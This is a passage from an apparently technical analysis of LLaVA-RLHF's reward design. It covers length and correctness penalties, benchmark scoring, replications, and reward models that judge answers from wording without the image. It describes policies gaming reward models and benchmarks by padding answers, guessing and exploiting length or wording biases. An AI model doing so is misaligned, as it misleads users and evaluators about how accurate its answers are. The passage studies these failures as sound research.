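The length penalty on detailed descriptions is large relative to the reward model's scores. If the reward model's probabilities are well calibrated, its 65 percent accuracy on held-out pairs implies that its scores for two answers to the same question typically differ by about 0.62 points, since $\sigma(0.62) \approx 0.65$. A detailed description loses that much with 14 extra tokens, and a general answer with 56.

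PPO should therefore have made detailed descriptions much shorter. Cutting one from 150 tokens to 50 reduces the length penalty by 4.5 points. Even if the starting model wrote such short descriptions only once in a million attempts, always writing them would add a KL penalty of only $0.1 \times \ln(10^6)$, or about 1.4 points. Yet the 7B model's LLaVA-Bench score for detailed description rose from 74.6 after SFT to 79.0 after Fact-RLHF. Perhaps GPT-4 rated the shorter descriptions higher, or the reward model scored long ones high enough to offset the length penalty, or the code scales the terms differently. The answer lengths, which are unpublished, would help distinguish these explanations.

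The largest gain on LLaVA-Bench was in complex reasoning, the only category where the reward included a length bonus. The 7B model's score in that category rose from 95.0 to 109.5, while its conversation score rose from 88.8 to 93.0. Complex reasoning also improved most in the 13B model. The bonus is too small to explain much of this. A more likely contributor is the lack of a length penalty on reasoning questions, which left any bias toward long explanations in the reward model unchecked.

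### True and invented words cost the same

The length term depends only on the token count, so deleting a correct sentence reduces the penalty as much as deleting an equally long invented one. The term can still reduce hallucination, but only in combination with the reward model or because of how errors are distributed.

Suppose the policy could add a 25-token sentence to a detailed description, and the reward model adds 1.3 points for a true sentence and 0.9 for an invented one. Without the length penalty, either sentence increases the total reward. With a penalty of 1.12 points for the 25 tokens, only the true one does. But if the reward model adds 1.3 points for either, both still increase the total reward, and if it adds 0.9 for either, the policy learns to leave out both. The penalty raises the score a sentence needs, but it doesn't make the reward model better at distinguishing true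 sentences from invented ones.

*Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* found hallucinations concentrated toward the end of long answers, so a policy that stops earlier may also help by cutting more false statements than true ones.

Shorter answers can also improve a benchmark result without making each claim more accurate. If each object has a 5 percent chance of error, cutting a description from twenty objects to ten lowers the response-level hallucination rate from 64 to 40 percent, while the claim-level rate stays at 5 percent. A test of the length penalty therefore needs claim-level rates and recall as well as the response-level rate.

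### What the correctness and incompleteness terms cover

The correctness term adds information that the reward model can't easily distort, because the right option comes from a human-annotated dataset. Two points is also a substantial reward, equivalent to an 88 percent preference. If the yes/no and multiple-choice questions count as general questions, two points would offset the length penalty on 179 extra tokens.

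However, the correctness term applies only to the 31 percent of PPO prompts that have a known correct option. The rest come from LLaVA conversations, whose open-ended questions give the policy the most room to invent details. Even where the term applies, it scores only the option chosen. If the question is whether there is a fork on the table, and there is one, the policy earns two points for "yes" even if it goes on to describe a spoon that isn't there.

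The term also encourages guessing. Wrong and irrelevant answers both earn 0, and saying the image is too unclear to tell presumably counts as irrelevant. A random guess earns an average of one point on a balanced yes/no question and half a point on a question with four options. This works against one of Sun and colleagues' hopes for reinforcement learning, that it might teach models to express uncertainty where supervised fine-tuning teaches them to speculate. The reward model could still score an honest "I can't tell" higher than a guess, but the difference would have to exceed the points a guess earns on average.

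The 8-point penalty for an incomplete answer matters most on reasoning questions. The paper doesn't define "incomplete", but it most likely means that the answer reached the 896-token limit before the policy ended it. The length term already subtracts 10 points from such an answer on a general question and 40 in a detailed description. On a reasoning question, the length term would add 2.5 points, its largest possible bonus, and the incompleteness penalty turns this into a net loss of 5.5. An 800-token answer that ends properly still gains 2.2 points for its length, regardless of how much of it is generic or invented.

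### The same length term in SALMON

Sun and colleagues took the length term from their work on text-only models. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes it in almost the same words, as the number of tokens divided by the maximum (1,024 in that paper), times a coefficient. The signs are reversed. SALMON's coefficient is +5 for general questions and −2 for reasoning questions, so a 25-token sentence adds 0.12 points on the former and subtracts 0.05 on the latter.

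SALMON trains a 70-billion-parameter language model called Dromedary-2 without human preference labels. A language model judges pairs of answers against written principles, and a reward model is trained on its judgments. Sun and colleagues found that this judge sometimes failed to recognize the more helpful answer, so they added the length bonus to compensate. They reasoned that users and well-trained assistants tend to prefer longer answers, which often examine a question more thoroughly. SALMON therefore used length as a proxy for quality, and the same association later made plain reward models easy to exploit.

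For images, the same research group decided that the association was harmful because verbose answers tend to contain more hallucinations. The change makes sense, since a text-only model can often add something true from general knowledge, whereas a model describing a photograph eventually runs out of things it can see. The reasoning questions also differ. SALMON's are mostly mathematics and step-by-step problems, where extra text after the solution is of little use, while LLaVA's ask for explanations and advice about a scene. Sun and colleagues don't say why they reward length on LLaVA's reasoning questions, and nothing they publish indicates that hallucination is less of a problem there.

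SALMON also has a remedy for wordiness that LLaVA-RLHF didn't adopt. In preliminary runs, the policy learned to give high-level advice instead of concrete solutions, to praise its own answers and to over-explain, such as by adding analogous examples after solving a math problem. Because SALMON's reward model takes its principles as text input, Sun and colleagues could write a new rule against each habit without collecting new preferences, and they call these rules "markedly effective". Such a rule can target one kind of filler, such as the general advice that made up much of LLaVA-RLHF's motorcycle answer, whereas a per-token penalty applies to all text. The reward model would still have to recognize invented objects to enforce a rule against them.

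### Length corrections tested on text models

A fixed penalty per token works best if the reward model's bias toward length is the same at every length and throughout training. Experiments on text-only models give reason to doubt both conditions. Singhal and colleagues scaled their length penalty by the standard deviation of the reward, and it kept PPO from improving the reward on two of three datasets. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ODIN* that the relation between reward and length can keep changing as the policy's answers change. They used a constant, hand-tuned coefficient for the length penalty, as in LLaVA-RLHF, and compared the result with a reward model designed to ignore length.

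ODIN's reward model has two output layers that share features. The sum of their scores is trained to predict human preferences in the usual way. Extra loss terms push one score to correlate with the token count and the other to be uncorrelated with it. PPO then uses only the uncorrelated score, so the policy gets no direct reward for length and the designers have no length penalty to tune.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on about 22,000 comparisons and used it to optimize Vicuna-7B, a text-only chat model, with PPO and with a simpler algorithm called ReMax. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 300 prompts with those of the starting model. Since GPT-4 may favor long answers, they plotted its scores against average answer length and looked for the method that scored highest at a given length. The length penalty improved on the plain reward model under both algorithms, and ODIN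 improved on the length penalty, although the comparison includes fewer length-penalty runs. Eight college students compared the best ODIN and length-penalty policies at three matched lengths, between about 220 and 265 tokens, and favored ODIN at all three.

On held-out preference data, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 with the ordinary reward model to 0.01 with ODIN, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Some length bias remained. When people had preferred the shorter answer of a pair, the ordinary reward model scored that answer higher 39 percent of the time and ODIN's did so 45 percent of the time, which is still below chance. People preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model favored the longer answer in about 78 percent of pairs and ODIN's in about 73 percent. A reward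 model can therefore show almost no correlation between reward and length across many different prompts and still tend to favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

The other doubtful condition is the shape of the bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from the token count alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model to keep predicting human preferences while making its scores uncorrelated with this curve, alternating between the two networks every eight steps.

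They compared their method with a plain reward model, a linear length penalty and ODIN. Each reward model picked the best of eight sampled answers. It also relabeled 8,000 preference pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on such pairs without running PPO. GPT-4 judged the results against the SFT model's answers, with a statistical correction for its liking for length. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model:

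| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Best of eight: corrected win rate (mean tokens) | DPO: corrected win rate (mean tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% (148) | 58.6% (254) |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% (144) | 57.7% (227) |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% (115) | 58.9% (244) |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% (125) | 62.2% (174) |

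The length penalty made little difference. It shortened DPO answers by about a tenth and lowered their corrected win rate by almost a point. On a second model, Gemma2-9B, it changed the corrected win rate by less than half a point with either best-of-eight selection or DPO, while bias fitting added 3.8 and 2.1 points respectively. A larger coefficient might have had more effect, at the risk of cutting useful content. Zhao and colleagues left out PPO because it takes a lot of computing power and is sensitive to settings, so the ranking may not hold for PPO. They also acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer, in which case removing all influence of length from the reward goes too far.

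If LLaVA-RLHF's reward model has a similarly curved length bias, the −40 coefficient fits it badly. Past 100 tokens, a description would gain little from the bias but still lose 1.12 points for every 25 more tokens, so the penalty would mostly penalize content instead of offsetting the bias. That might be acceptable if most late sentences were invented, but it would be a poor way to correct the reward model. ODIN and bias fitting avoid this mismatch, but they don't make a reward model better at checking a sentence against an image. Even if the reward model no longer favored length, the policy could still exploit fluency or confident detail.

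No run in LLaVA-RLHF's ablation isolates the penalties, and the experiments with ODIN and bias fitting involve no images. The penalties need testing both with and without captions. The length penalty sharpens whatever distinction the reward model already makes between true and invented sentences, so it may work well with captions and badly without them. A test in a vision-language model would need at least four PPO runs from the same SFT model: with neither addition, with captions only, with penalties only and with both. Separating the effects of the length and correctness penalties would take further runs.

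## Why LLaVA-RLHF's scores rose while its hallucination rate did not fall

The final LLaVA-RLHF models, trained with captions and penalties, scored higher on MMHal-Bench than the SFT models they started from but hallucinated about as often. Sun and colleagues report that the 7B model's score rose from 1.76 to 2.05, while its hallucination rate went from 67 to 68 percent. The 13B model's score rose from 2.43 to 2.53, and its hallucination rate went from 55 to 57 percent. The benchmark has 96 questions, so the 7B model gave one more answer with a hallucination and the 13B model gave two more.

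The hallucination rates show no reduction, and the changes are too small to reliably show an increase. If the SFT and PPO answers were independent samples, the difference between two rates near 67 percent would have a standard error of about seven points. The models answered the same questions, which probably makes the error somewhat smaller, but the benchmark could still have missed a real drop of five points. The 7B model's score gain of 0.29 is also uncertain, since it is roughly one standard error if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2. LLaVA-Bench provides stronger evidence that judged quality improved, with the 7B model rising from 86.3 to 94.1 and the 13B model from 85.2 to 95.6.

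In their abstract, Sun and colleagues claim a 60 percent improvement on MMHal-Bench over other baselines, without naming them. In their results, the best model from another group is the 13B InstructBLIP, which scores 2.14 and hallucinates in 58 percent of its answers. The 13B LLaVA-RLHF scores 18 percent higher but hallucinates in only one fewer answer.

### Where the extra points came from

The MMHal-Bench scale in effect gives an answer 3 points for being free of hallucination, and all other points are for informativeness. Multiplying each model's published average by 96 gives its total score, and the hallucination rate determines how many of those points come from each source.

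| Model | Average score | Answers with a hallucination | Points for avoiding hallucination | Points for informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 1.55 | 73 | 69 | 80 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 1.76 | 64 | 96 | 73 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 2.05 | 65 | 93 | 104 |
| LLaVA 13B | 1.11 | 81 | 45 | 62 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 2.43 | 53 | 129 | 104 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 2.53 | 55 | 123 | 120 |

PPO added 31 informativeness points to the 7B model's total and 16 to the 13B model's. Both models lost a few points for hallucination. The whole rise in the average score therefore came from answers that GPT-4 rated as more informative.

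The better fine-tuning data had the opposite effect on the 7B model. LLaVA-SFT+ hallucinated in nine fewer answers than the original LLaVA and scored slightly lower on informativeness. At 13B, it hallucinated in 28 fewer answers, but Sun and colleagues had chosen the questions because the original 13B LLaVA got them wrong, so almost any other model would look better.

The scores by question type are too noisy to show which abilities improved. Each type has only twelve questions, so one answer that goes from 0 to 6 raises the average by half a point. The 7B model gained most on comparisons between objects and got slightly worse on questions about absent objects, while the reverse was true of the 13B model. The 13B model's counting score also fell from 3.25 to 2.25.

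On detailed descriptions of the whole image, the 7B model's average score rose from 1.17 to 1.75 and the 13B model's rose from 1.50 to 2.25. Both averages are still low. A description that contains hallucinations can earn up to 2 points, so the 7B model could average 1.75 even if all its descriptions contained them.

Short or evasive answers can also score well on MMHal-Bench, but they would have lowered the hallucination rate too. Suppose the 7B policy had replaced 20 hallucinated answers, each rated 1, with such replies, each rated 3. Its score would have risen from 2.05 to 2.47 and its hallucination rate would have fallen from 68 to 47 percent, without the model getting any better at recognizing what was in the images. A lower hallucination rate on this benchmark therefore does not by itself show that a model has become more faithful.

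### What the judge could check

Besides the smokestack answer, the worked examples for GPT-4 include one that describes a panda on a tree branch and adds that the picture captures its natural habitat and shows its beauty and rarity. Sun and colleagues class this answer as free of hallucination, but the human-written reference mentions only branches, a panda and a blurry background, which would also fit a photo taken in a zoo.

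Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts on 94 percent of answers from the original 13B LLaVA and the open model IDEFICS-80B. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84 percent of LLaVA's answers and 61 percent of IDEFICS's, so a judge that flagged every answer would have agreed with people roughly 70 percent of the time, much less often than GPT-4 did. But neither model had been trained with PPO, which may produce errors that are harder to catch because it favors whatever a reward model fails to penalize.

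Without the image, informativeness is easier to judge than hallucination. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), people who saw only the text agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was more informative on 91 percent of 100 pairs from one benchmark and 94 percent of 100 pairs from another. A text-only judge should therefore be good at measuring informativeness, the part of the MMHal-Bench score that PPO raised, but its ability to detect hallucinations depends on what the object list and the reference answer include.

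Two later projects found this information insufficient. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, checked common wins and losses on MMHal-Bench by hand and disagreed with the text-only judge about 20 percent of the time. The judge erred in both directions and often underrated helpfulness. They built a version of the benchmark in which the judge, GPT-4o, also receives the image.

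*RLHF-V* concluded that GPT-4 couldn't reliably detect hallucinations from such incomplete annotations and used human annotators instead. The annotators found hallucinations in 63 of the 13B LLaVA-RLHF's 96 answers, compared with 55 in GPT-4's original count. For the original LLaVA, they found 68, compared with GPT-4's 81. LLaVA-RLHF's advantage over LLaVA thus shrank from 26 answers to five. This comparison assumes that both projects tested the 13B LLaVA, which their similar LLaVA-Bench results suggest. The human count comes from a competing project, and its annotators may have applied a different standard from GPT-4's, but a stricter standard alone would have raised both counts.

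Giving the judge the image doesn't remove every bias. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) compares two methods for reducing hallucination on 50 COCO images, with GPT-4o as the judge. Answers produced with one method, PAI, often repeated content, which inflated their ratings for both hallucination and detail. This observation comes from the developers of the rival method, who added a separate fluency rating to counter the problem.

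### How length changes the rate

If each claim in an answer has the same probability $p$ of being false, independently of the others, the probability that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one hallucination is

$$h = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

With a 5 percent error per claim, going from 5 claims to 15 raises this probability from 23 to 54 percent.

The same formula makes the flat rate on MMHal-Bench harder to interpret. If the 7B model's answers grew from 5 claims to 15 while the response-level rate stayed at about 67 percent, the error rate per claim must have fallen from about 20 percent to 7 percent, which looks like a large improvement in accuracy.

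Padding can produce the same figures. If an answer makes five claims, one of them false, adding ten generic claims that would be true of almost any image lowers the share of false claims from 20 percent to 7 percent, but the reader still gets the same false claim. Telling padding from better vision would require counting the false claims in each answer and the true claims that are specific to the image, and the MMHal-Bench ratings contain neither count.

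*RLHF-V* includes an example of such padding, in which models are asked what time a photo of a kitchen was taken. InstructBLIP answers in seven words that it was daytime. LLaVA-RLHF takes 167 words to give the same conclusion four times, and cites bottles, cups and bowls as evidence, reasoning that people tend to prepare meals during the day. *RLHF-V* uses this example to show a contrast with its own model, so it may not be typical. But it shows how an answer can gain several correct sentences without telling the reader anything more about the time.

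Real errors are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. In RLHF-V's test of detailed image descriptions, 18.9 percent of the objects that LLaVA-RLHF mentioned were not in the image. One of the model's sample descriptions names six kinds of object (a dog, a television, people, remotes, a chair and a bowl). If errors were independent, about 72 percent of six-object descriptions would contain a hallucination. In the test, 38.1 percent of descriptions did, so either most descriptions name far fewer objects or the errors cluster in some descriptions.

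Errors probably cluster because a familiar scene can suggest several absent objects at once. RLHF-V reports that LLaVA-RLHF's hallucination rate for the ten most common living-room objects was 23.7 percent over the whole test and 34.5 percent on images of living rooms. When errors cluster, extra length raises the response-level rate less than the formula predicts. Errors also tend to appear late in long answers, which has the opposite effect.

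### More caution on yes/no questions

PPO changed how the models answered direct questions about objects. On POPE, the 13B model's F1 fell from 82.8 to 81.9, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 41.9 to 39.0 percent. Both measures also fell for the 7B model.

Half of the POPE questions concern absent objects, so we can calculate how often a model says "yes" to present and absent objects from its accuracy $a$ and its overall share of "yes" answers $s$. The rates are $a+s-0.5$ for present objects and $s-a+0.5$ for absent ones. The table uses averages over POPE's three sets of questions.

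| Model | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when the object is absent |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 80.2% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 74.7% | 8.9% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 72.8% | 5.2% |

False confirmations, one kind of hallucination, fell by about a third in both models, which a user who cares mainly about invented objects might welcome. But the models also denied more objects that were present, so overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

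This caution may not extend to descriptions, where the policy selects which objects to mention. Sun and colleagues note that yes/no results sometimes disagree with a model's detailed descriptions. This is one reason they chose open-ended questions for MMHal-Bench.

### What other groups measured

Later projects have tested the released LLaVA-RLHF models, mostly alongside LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA trained on 665,000 instruction examples without preference training. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated the official LLaVA-RLHF models as baselines for its own method.

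The table compares the 13B versions. Object HalBench measures hallucinated objects in detailed descriptions of COCO images, much as CHAIR does. AMBER tests both descriptions and answers to yes/no questions. For MHumanEval, human annotators mark hallucinations of every type in 50 detailed descriptions and in answers to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions.

| Measure (lower is better) | Tested by | LLaVA-RLHF 13B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
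|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | *RLHF-V* | 38.1% | 46.3% |
| Object HalBench, absent objects among those mentioned | *RLHF-V* | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | Lim and colleagues | 47.0% | 50.4% |
| Object HalBench, absent objects among those mentioned | Lim and colleagues | 12.4% | 14.3% |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | Lim and colleagues | 35.7% | 31.0% |
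| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (GPT-4 as judge) | Lim and colleagues | 66% | 54% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (human annotators) | *RLHF-V* | 65.6% | 52.1% |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination | *RLHF-V* | 72.6% | 61.0% |

LLaVA-RLHF did better than LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench and worse on the other three benchmarks. The two groups' results agree in direction on the benchmarks they both ran. One possible reason for the split is that Fact-RLHF's reward model was given captions of COCO images during training. Those captions would help it penalize invented common COCO objects, which Object HalBench counts, but would not help it penalize errors about other details.

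The MHumanEval figures also suggest that most of LLaVA-RLHF's extra hallucinations occurred on the MMHal-Bench questions, most of which need only a short answer. LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated in 63 of the 96 answers to these questions and LLaVA-1.5 in 50. If MHumanEval uses the same human verdicts on those answers, the counts for the 50 detailed descriptions were much closer, at 43 and 39. This is consistent with the idea that LLaVA-RLHF's habit of extending short answers caused many of the additional errors.

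The AMBER results are similar tentative evidence. Of the objects that the 13B models mentioned, 6.9 percent were absent from the image for LLaVA-RLHF and 6.7 percent for LLaVA-1.5. Both models mentioned just over half of the objects that AMBER's annotators had listed, yet LLaVA-RLHF's descriptions were more likely to contain a hallucination. Under the independence formula, these figures correspond to about 6.2 object mentions per description for LLaVA-RLHF and 5.3 for LLaVA-1.5. The gap could come from these extra mentions or from a difference in how errors cluster, and average answer lengths would help to decide between the two.

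At 7B, Lim and colleagues found hallucinations in 42.5 percent of LLaVA-RLHF's AMBER descriptions, compared with 32.5 percent of LLaVA-1.5's. On AMBER's questions about whether an object exists, LLaVA-RLHF was right 67.4 percent of the time and LLaVA-1.5 87.4 percent. At 13B, LLaVA-RLHF did better on the same questions, 93.8 percent to 83.8 percent. Because the difference on these questions reverses between model sizes, it is hard to attribute to PPO.

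Later evaluations of the 13B model on MMHal-Bench have also produced worse results than the published ones. Sun and colleagues reported a score of 2.53 and a hallucination rate of 57 percent. Lim and colleagues obtained 2.14 and 66 percent, and *RLAIF-V* (2024) reports 2.02 and 62.5 percent. Both later scores are lower than the published score by four or five times the gain that Sun and colleagues found from PPO. A change of judge may explain part of this, since *SHIELD* (2025) notes that OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 version that originally graded the benchmark. For the 7B model, Lim and colleagues obtained almost the published score, 2.06, with a slightly lower hallucination rate of 64 percent.

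RLAIF-V's figures for Object HalBench and MHumanEval are identical to those in RLHF-V, so they don't count as a replication. Its new evidence comes from its own benchmark, RefoMB, in which an automatic judge uses a thorough written description of each image to compare each model's answers with those of GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images. On 99 instructions, the 13B LLaVA-RLHF won 26.3 percent of comparisons for trustworthiness, the lowest of any model tested, while the 7B LLaVA-1.5 won 36.9 percent. When the judge also considered helpfulness, LLaVA-RLHF won 17.2 percent and LLaVA-1.5 16.2 percent, apparently because LLaVA-RLHF's greater helpfulness made up for its lower trustworthiness.

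The RLHF-V team reproduced only some of the published gains on LLaVA-Bench. It measured 93.8 for the 13B model on conversation and 111.4 on complex reasoning, both close to the published figures. On detailed description it measured 74.3, whereas Sun and colleagues had reported 75.5 before PPO and 82.5 after. The improvement reappeared in reasoning, where a model can write at length from general knowledge, but not in the category that depends most on describing the image. Each category has only 30 questions, so the difference in detailed description could be due to chance.

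None of these comparisons isolates the effect of PPO, because LLaVA-RLHF did not start from LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated more on several tests than LLaVA-1.5, which had different fine-tuning data and no preference training. The evidence for the change from LLaVA-SFT+ to LLaVA-RLHF is still the original results by Sun and colleagues.

### A weak signal against hallucination

Length and the grading scale explain how the score could rise at a constant hallucination rate, but not why a reward model given captions failed to lower that rate. Part of the reason may be that the reward model had learned too little about hallucination.

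Sun and colleagues also used the Fact-RLHF reward model to filter training data. They removed 70, 50 or 30 percent of the LLaVA data and fine-tuned a model on the rest. The resulting models scored 81.2, 81.5 and 81.8 respectively on LLaVA-Bench, close to the original 7B LLaVA's 81.0, and results on MMHal-Bench, POPE and MMBench hardly changed. If the reward model had reliably preferred faithful answers, the remaining data should have contained fewer hallucinations. Sun and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have been too weak, or that a model can't learn to recognize its own hallucinations from good examples alone. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

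The preference labels may also have carried little information about hallucination. *RLHF-V* trained its model on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons, which it describes as preference data on hallucination, and separately on its own corrected answers. About 200 corrections reduced hallucination as much as the 2,200 comparisons did. Both runs used a variant of DPO, so the experiment tests the labels rather than PPO.

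LLaVA-RLHF's full dataset has 10,000 comparisons. If the 2,200 comparisons are the only ones that workers decided based on hallucination, the other 7,800 mostly recorded which answer was more helpful, and the reward model was trained on about three and a half times as many examples of helpfulness as of faithfulness. Sun and colleagues were considering a separate reward model for honesty, which would let them prioritize honesty over helpfulness, but they left it for future work.

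## Reward models that score the text without using the image

In some preference datasets, the wording of two answers is enough to predict which one is preferred. A reward model trained on such pairs can pass its tests while hardly using the image, and the policy then earns little extra reward for describing the image correctly. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *The Devil Is in the Details* by training reward models on the same pairs with and without the images.

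### The same pairs with and without images

They used three public datasets. VLFeedback has about 79,000 training instructions with four answers each and preferences from GPT-4V. POVID has about 16,000 instructions, and its rejected answers are standard answers with hallucinations inserted. The RLHF-V dataset has about 5,000 instructions, and its preferred answers are human corrections of a model's errors. The test sets have 1,000 instructions for VLFeedback and 400 for each of the others, and share no images with the training sets.

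Each reward model started from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, with the usual output layer replaced by a linear layer that produces a score. Li and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained the text-only versions from the same weights on the same pairs, without the images. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher.

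| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Without images | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Models trained and tested without images scored an average of 1.2 points lower than models given images. The models trained with images did use them a little, since they lost an average of 2.8 points when the images were removed at test time. On RLHF-V, a model that never saw an image scored 85.5 percent, so the 87 percent reached with images does not by itself show that the reward model had learned to compare answers with images.

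Testing each multimodal reward model on the other two datasets gave much worse results.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averaged 91.4 percent when models were tested on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1 percent when they were tested on other datasets. The model trained on POVID was perfect on POVID's test pairs but no better than chance on RLHF-V's. The text-only models also transferred poorly. The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences between datasets, because a model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8 percent on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3 percent for a model trained on all of VLFeedback.

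To connect the poor transfer to the wording, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model ranked each pair correctly. The multimodal model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right (range 14.2 to 57.5). Part of this gap would probably appear between any two reward models, since ambiguous or mislabeled pairs are hard for both. Comparing two multimodal models trained from different starting points would show how large that part is.

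### Length is only one of the cues

Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VaPR*, counted answer lengths in several other datasets, all built for DPO. Their counts and those by Li and colleagues show that the preferred answer is often the shorter one.

| Dataset | Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 67.8% | Li and colleagues |
| VLFeedback | 59.8% | Li and colleagues |
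| RLAIF-V | 45% | Wadhawan and colleagues |
| HA-DPO | 41% | Wadhawan and colleagues |
| CSR | 38% | Wadhawan and colleagues |
| POVID | 31.5% | Li and colleagues |
| POVID | 24% | Wadhawan and colleagues |
| VaPR | 21% | Wadhawan and colleagues |

The two counts for POVID may differ because of the unit (Wadhawan and colleagues counted tokens) or the portion of the data, but they agree on the direction. Inserting a hallucination into an answer tends to add words. VaPR's 21 percent is a weaker clue than it looks, because its rejected answers change only the words needed to make them wrong. When they are longer, they are longer by an average of one token, compared with 13 in POVID.

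Choosing between answers by length alone would get at most about 68 percent of pairs right on POVID and RLHF-V, and 60 percent on VLFeedback. The text-only reward models did far better. When Li and colleagues removed test pairs until preferred and rejected answers were balanced for length, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so they must have learned other patterns in the wording.

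The transfer results support the same conclusion. The preferred answer is usually the longer one in VLFeedback and the shorter one in POVID, yet the model trained on VLFeedback ranked 89.5 percent of POVID's pairs correctly. If it had relied mainly on length, it would have ranked most of those pairs incorrectly.

Li and colleagues identified one such regularity in POVID. The inserted hallucinations often add descriptive details that the question didn't ask for, so a model can learn to penalize irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. In one constructed example, slight changes to the two answers made both the multimodal and the text-only model prefer the wrong one. This is only one example, but the perfect score on POVID suggests that this cue, or others like it, appears throughout the dataset.

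### From a shortcut in the loss to a reward for wording

The Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. If the preferred answer scores $\Delta$ points higher, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has magnitude $\sigma(-\Delta)$. Before the model has learned anything, $\Delta = 0$, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient magnitude is 0.5. If wording alone produces a difference of 3, both fall to about 0.05, and the pair then contributes very little to training the model to check the image.

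Li and colleagues think that models learn the wording first because it is easier. An image contains many details, few of which matter to any one comparison. When they split each image into more, finer pieces for the reward model, its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets generally rose, but going from six pieces to twelve hardly reduced its dependence on wording.

The effect on a policy is easiest to see in the extreme case of a reward $r(x,y)$ that ignores the image completely. The policy that maximizes such a reward minus the KL penalty is

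$$\pi^*(y\mid I,x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid I,x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The image $I$ appears only in the starting model's probabilities. Training adds only a preference for certain wordings, which is the same for every image. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a true caption and one with an invented dog, and the second scores 0.2 points higher because of its phrasing. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in LLaVA-RLHF, the optimal policy writes the caption with the invented dog about seven times as often as the true one. A reward model that uses the image can also lead the policy to favor false captions if it shares the policy's visual errors.

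None of this shows that a PPO policy has exploited such a shortcut. Li and colleagues trained no policies, and a policy might not exploit a shortcut in its reward model. PPO can reinforce the favored wording only if the policy sometimes produces it, and the KL penalty may keep the policy from shifting far toward that wording. Not every shortcut favors long answers, and a policy trained against the POVID reward model might well become terse.

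It's also unclear how far the finding applies to LLaVA-RLHF. Both answers in each of its pairs came from the same model, so the preferred one may be harder to identify from wording alone than in POVID or RLHF-V, where one answer is an edited version of the other. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model matched only 65 percent of held-out human choices. Scoring those pairs again without the images would show how much of that agreement came from the text.

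### Reweighting the pairs that wording can't settle

Li and colleagues' remedy uses a text-only reward model to find the pairs for which the image matters. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make two copies of the starting reward model. The main one receives images and text, the auxiliary one only text.
2. For each preference pair, compute the main model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ and the auxiliary model's loss $\mathcal{L}_t$.
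3. Compute the weight $w = \mathcal{L}_t / (\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t)$ and treat it as a constant, so that neither model can lower its loss by changing the weight.
4. Update the main model with $w\,\mathcal{L}$ and the auxiliary model with $\mathcal{L}_t$.
5. After training, discard the auxiliary model.

If the main model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other and the text-only model scores it one point lower, their losses are 0.31 and 1.31, and the pair's weight is 0.81. If the two models' scores are swapped, the weight is 0.19. A pair on which both models have the same loss gets a weight of 0.5, so the method still uses pairs that can be judged from the text alone. Label noise is a possible weakness, because the text-only model may also have a high loss on a mislabeled pair, and the pair's weight rises if the main model begins to memorize it.

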